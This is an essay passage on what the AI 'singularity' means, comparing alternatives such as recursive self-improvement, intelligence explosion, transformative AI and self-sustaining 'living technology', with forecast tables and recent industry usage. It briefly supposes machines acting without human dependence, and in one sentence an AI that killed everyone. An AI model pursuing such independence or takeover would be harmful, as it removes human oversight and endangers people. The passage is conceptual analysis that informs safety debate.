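*Recursive self-improvement* refers only to the mechanism of a singularity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor "fully autonomously", and adds that "we are not there yet". Scientific American's report on that post described successors built "with little human input", a looser condition. Ord deliberately includes cases where people still do nearly all the work, and gives early examples such as the use of AI to find better training methods in 2016. The process has therefore been going on for years by Ord's definition and had not started by Anthropic's.

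*Takeoff* is a useful word because it makes listeners ask how fast the change will be. Vinge himself used it in 2005 for a transition that might take years or less than 100 hours. But the word doesn't specify the starting point or the endpoint, so forecasters who use it have to state both.

*Intelligence revolution* and *transformative AI* still convey the scale of the change. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or greater. Economists can look for such a transition in output and employment figures. However, neither term requires greater-than-human intelligence, so both fit either of Vinge's two futures. Neither term suggests that forecasting might fail. "Intelligence revolution" could also be misread as referring to spies, which Bostrom's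 "machine intelligence revolution" avoids.

The writer Blake Elias makes the most original proposal, which is to replace the singularity with the passage from dead technology to living technology. A living thing makes and maintains itself, whereas a car factory doesn't make car factories. Elias doesn't think the threshold can be a loss of human control, because he thinks society has never controlled the technology it creates. But technology still depends on people. If everyone disappeared tomorrow, data centres would rust and driverless taxis would run out of charge. The passage to living technology would be complete when machines could keep working and improving without us.

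This threshold is clearer than most, and it matters for safety, because a machine that killed everyone before reaching it would soon break down. But it concerns independence rather than intelligence. Mining robots no cleverer than ants could cross it if they could repair, copy and gradually improve themselves. A superhuman mind in a data centre that still needed human electricians would not have crossed it, though Vinge would consider its existence the singularity.

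### One forecast, rewritten three ways

The sentence "The singularity will come by 2045" uses Kurzweil's date, which is now nineteen years away. Bostrom remarks that about two decades is ideal for predicting radical change, because it is near enough to get attention but leaves time for breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe in detail.

The table replaces "singularity" with three of the alternatives and lists a possible test for each resulting forecast. For each forecast, the last column describes a world in which only that one comes true.

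| By the end of 2045... | A possible test | A world in which only this comes true |
|---|---|---|
| there will have been an intelligence explosion, in GovAI's sense | AI makes three years' progress, at the 2026 rate, within six months. On Epoch's index, that is about 42 points instead of 7 | One company's systems improve this fast and then stall, and governments keep them out of general use |
| AI will have transformed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did | World output doubles within four years, mainly because of AI | AI improves steadily, and billions of copies of systems no better than a competent professional do most of the work, while people maintain the machines |
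| some technology will be living, in Elias's sense | A mine, a power station and a chip factory run for ten years without human help and make better machines at the end than at the start | Simple robots manage this at one remote site, and life elsewhere changes little |

Even these versions need more detail. Bostrom calculates from Hanson's figures that another change in growth as large as the last two would make the world economy double about every two weeks. A forecaster who expects that is predicting something far more extreme than one who expects a doubling in four years.

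Suppose a forecaster gives the explosion a 60 per cent chance, the economic transformation 40 and living technology 10. Her forecast for the singularity must be at least 60 per cent if she would call any one of them a singularity, but at most 10 per cent if she would use the word only when all three had happened. She could truthfully give a newspaper either forecast without changing her estimates for the three events.

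None of the three forecasts requires a mind greater than human. Anyone who means what Vinge meant needs a fourth forecast, that by 2045 some mind will far exceed people in nearly every field. This forecast too could come true while the others failed, for example if linear takeover slowly produced such a mind and that mind depended on human technicians.

### What would people lose?

"Singularity" is already established and hard to replace. Steve, who defended the term on Templeton's blog, said that as an Esperantist he knew how difficult it was to change the language people use. He also doubted there would be time to spread a new term if the event was as close as some people thought.

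A single name is also useful for ideas that people want to discuss together. Yudkowsky accepts that the core claims of his three schools support each other, and it would be tiresome to write "superhuman minds, which speed up progress and make the future harder to predict" in every paragraph. Historians similarly use "the Renaissance" for changes in painting, scholarship and politics, though they disagree about when it began and whether it was one thing. But historians can settle what a colleague means by going back to the paintings and books, while people who discuss the singularity have only each other's definitions.

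Vinge's main reason for the name in 2005 was that the rules would change profoundly and that what came afterwards would be less predictable than what came before. Of the replacements, only "blind corner" clearly keeps this meaning. Dvorsky's complaint that "singularity" describes what we don't know could even count in the word's favour. Astronomers don't know what dark matter is made of, but the term is useful because they can say which observations they are trying to explain.

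By that standard, someone who says our models will fail at the singularity should be able to say which models. Tyler argues that no single date could mark the failure of prediction, because some things become unpredictable within seconds and others stay predictable for billions of years. He is right that forecasts don't all fail together, but one event can still ruin many of them. In the spring of 2020, the pandemic ruined forecasts of air travel, oil demand and school attendance, but it didn't affect the accuracy of eclipse tables.

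Writers can also keep the word and define it. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* notes the "considerable confusion" about the term, then defines it as an unprecedented break in human history, triggered by AI systems comprehensively more intelligent than people. This gives readers a familiar term with one meaning, but other people will quote the sentences that contain the word and leave out the definition.

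Vinge did not mind some of the associations that Bostrom wanted to avoid. His list of reasons for the name ends with "The apocalyptic endpoint of radical optimism", followed by a smiley.

### What do researchers and companies write?

Some of the most prominent documents of 2025 and 2026 use narrower terms when they need to define or measure something. GovAI's paper uses "intelligence explosion" and explains how one could happen. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, but companies could add the equivalent of millions more by running many copies of an AI researcher. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026), an Axios report on AI pioneers' warnings, also uses the phrase.

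Companies favour "recursive self-improvement". Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the term in June 2026 and that OpenAI had used it in a post the previous December. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that the researcher Lilian Weng joined OpenAI to lead work on recursive self-improvement, and that a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars. The same article says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers "the AI exponential". Taken literally, that phrase doesn't imply a special date.

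Clark has used both kinds of language. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), published that May, described a "takeoff towards fully automated AI R&D". People can check that claim by asking how much of the research still needs humans. He also wrote that full automation would lead to a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future", which expresses much of Vinge's idea without a special term. Five months later he told the bankers in Bangkok that the singularity was here. He may have thought they were more likely to recognise the older word.

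Some technical papers use "singularity" in its mathematical sense. Because that sense is precise, Ord can prove that there can be no singularity if each round of improvement takes at least some fixed time. Bellina and colleagues raise a similar objection.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in much the same way. In its simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of the work in other sectors "generates a singularity within six years". An economist will read that as a result about equations, which holds only if the assumptions do. Someone who knows the word from Musk's posts could easily read it as a prediction of when humans will lose control.
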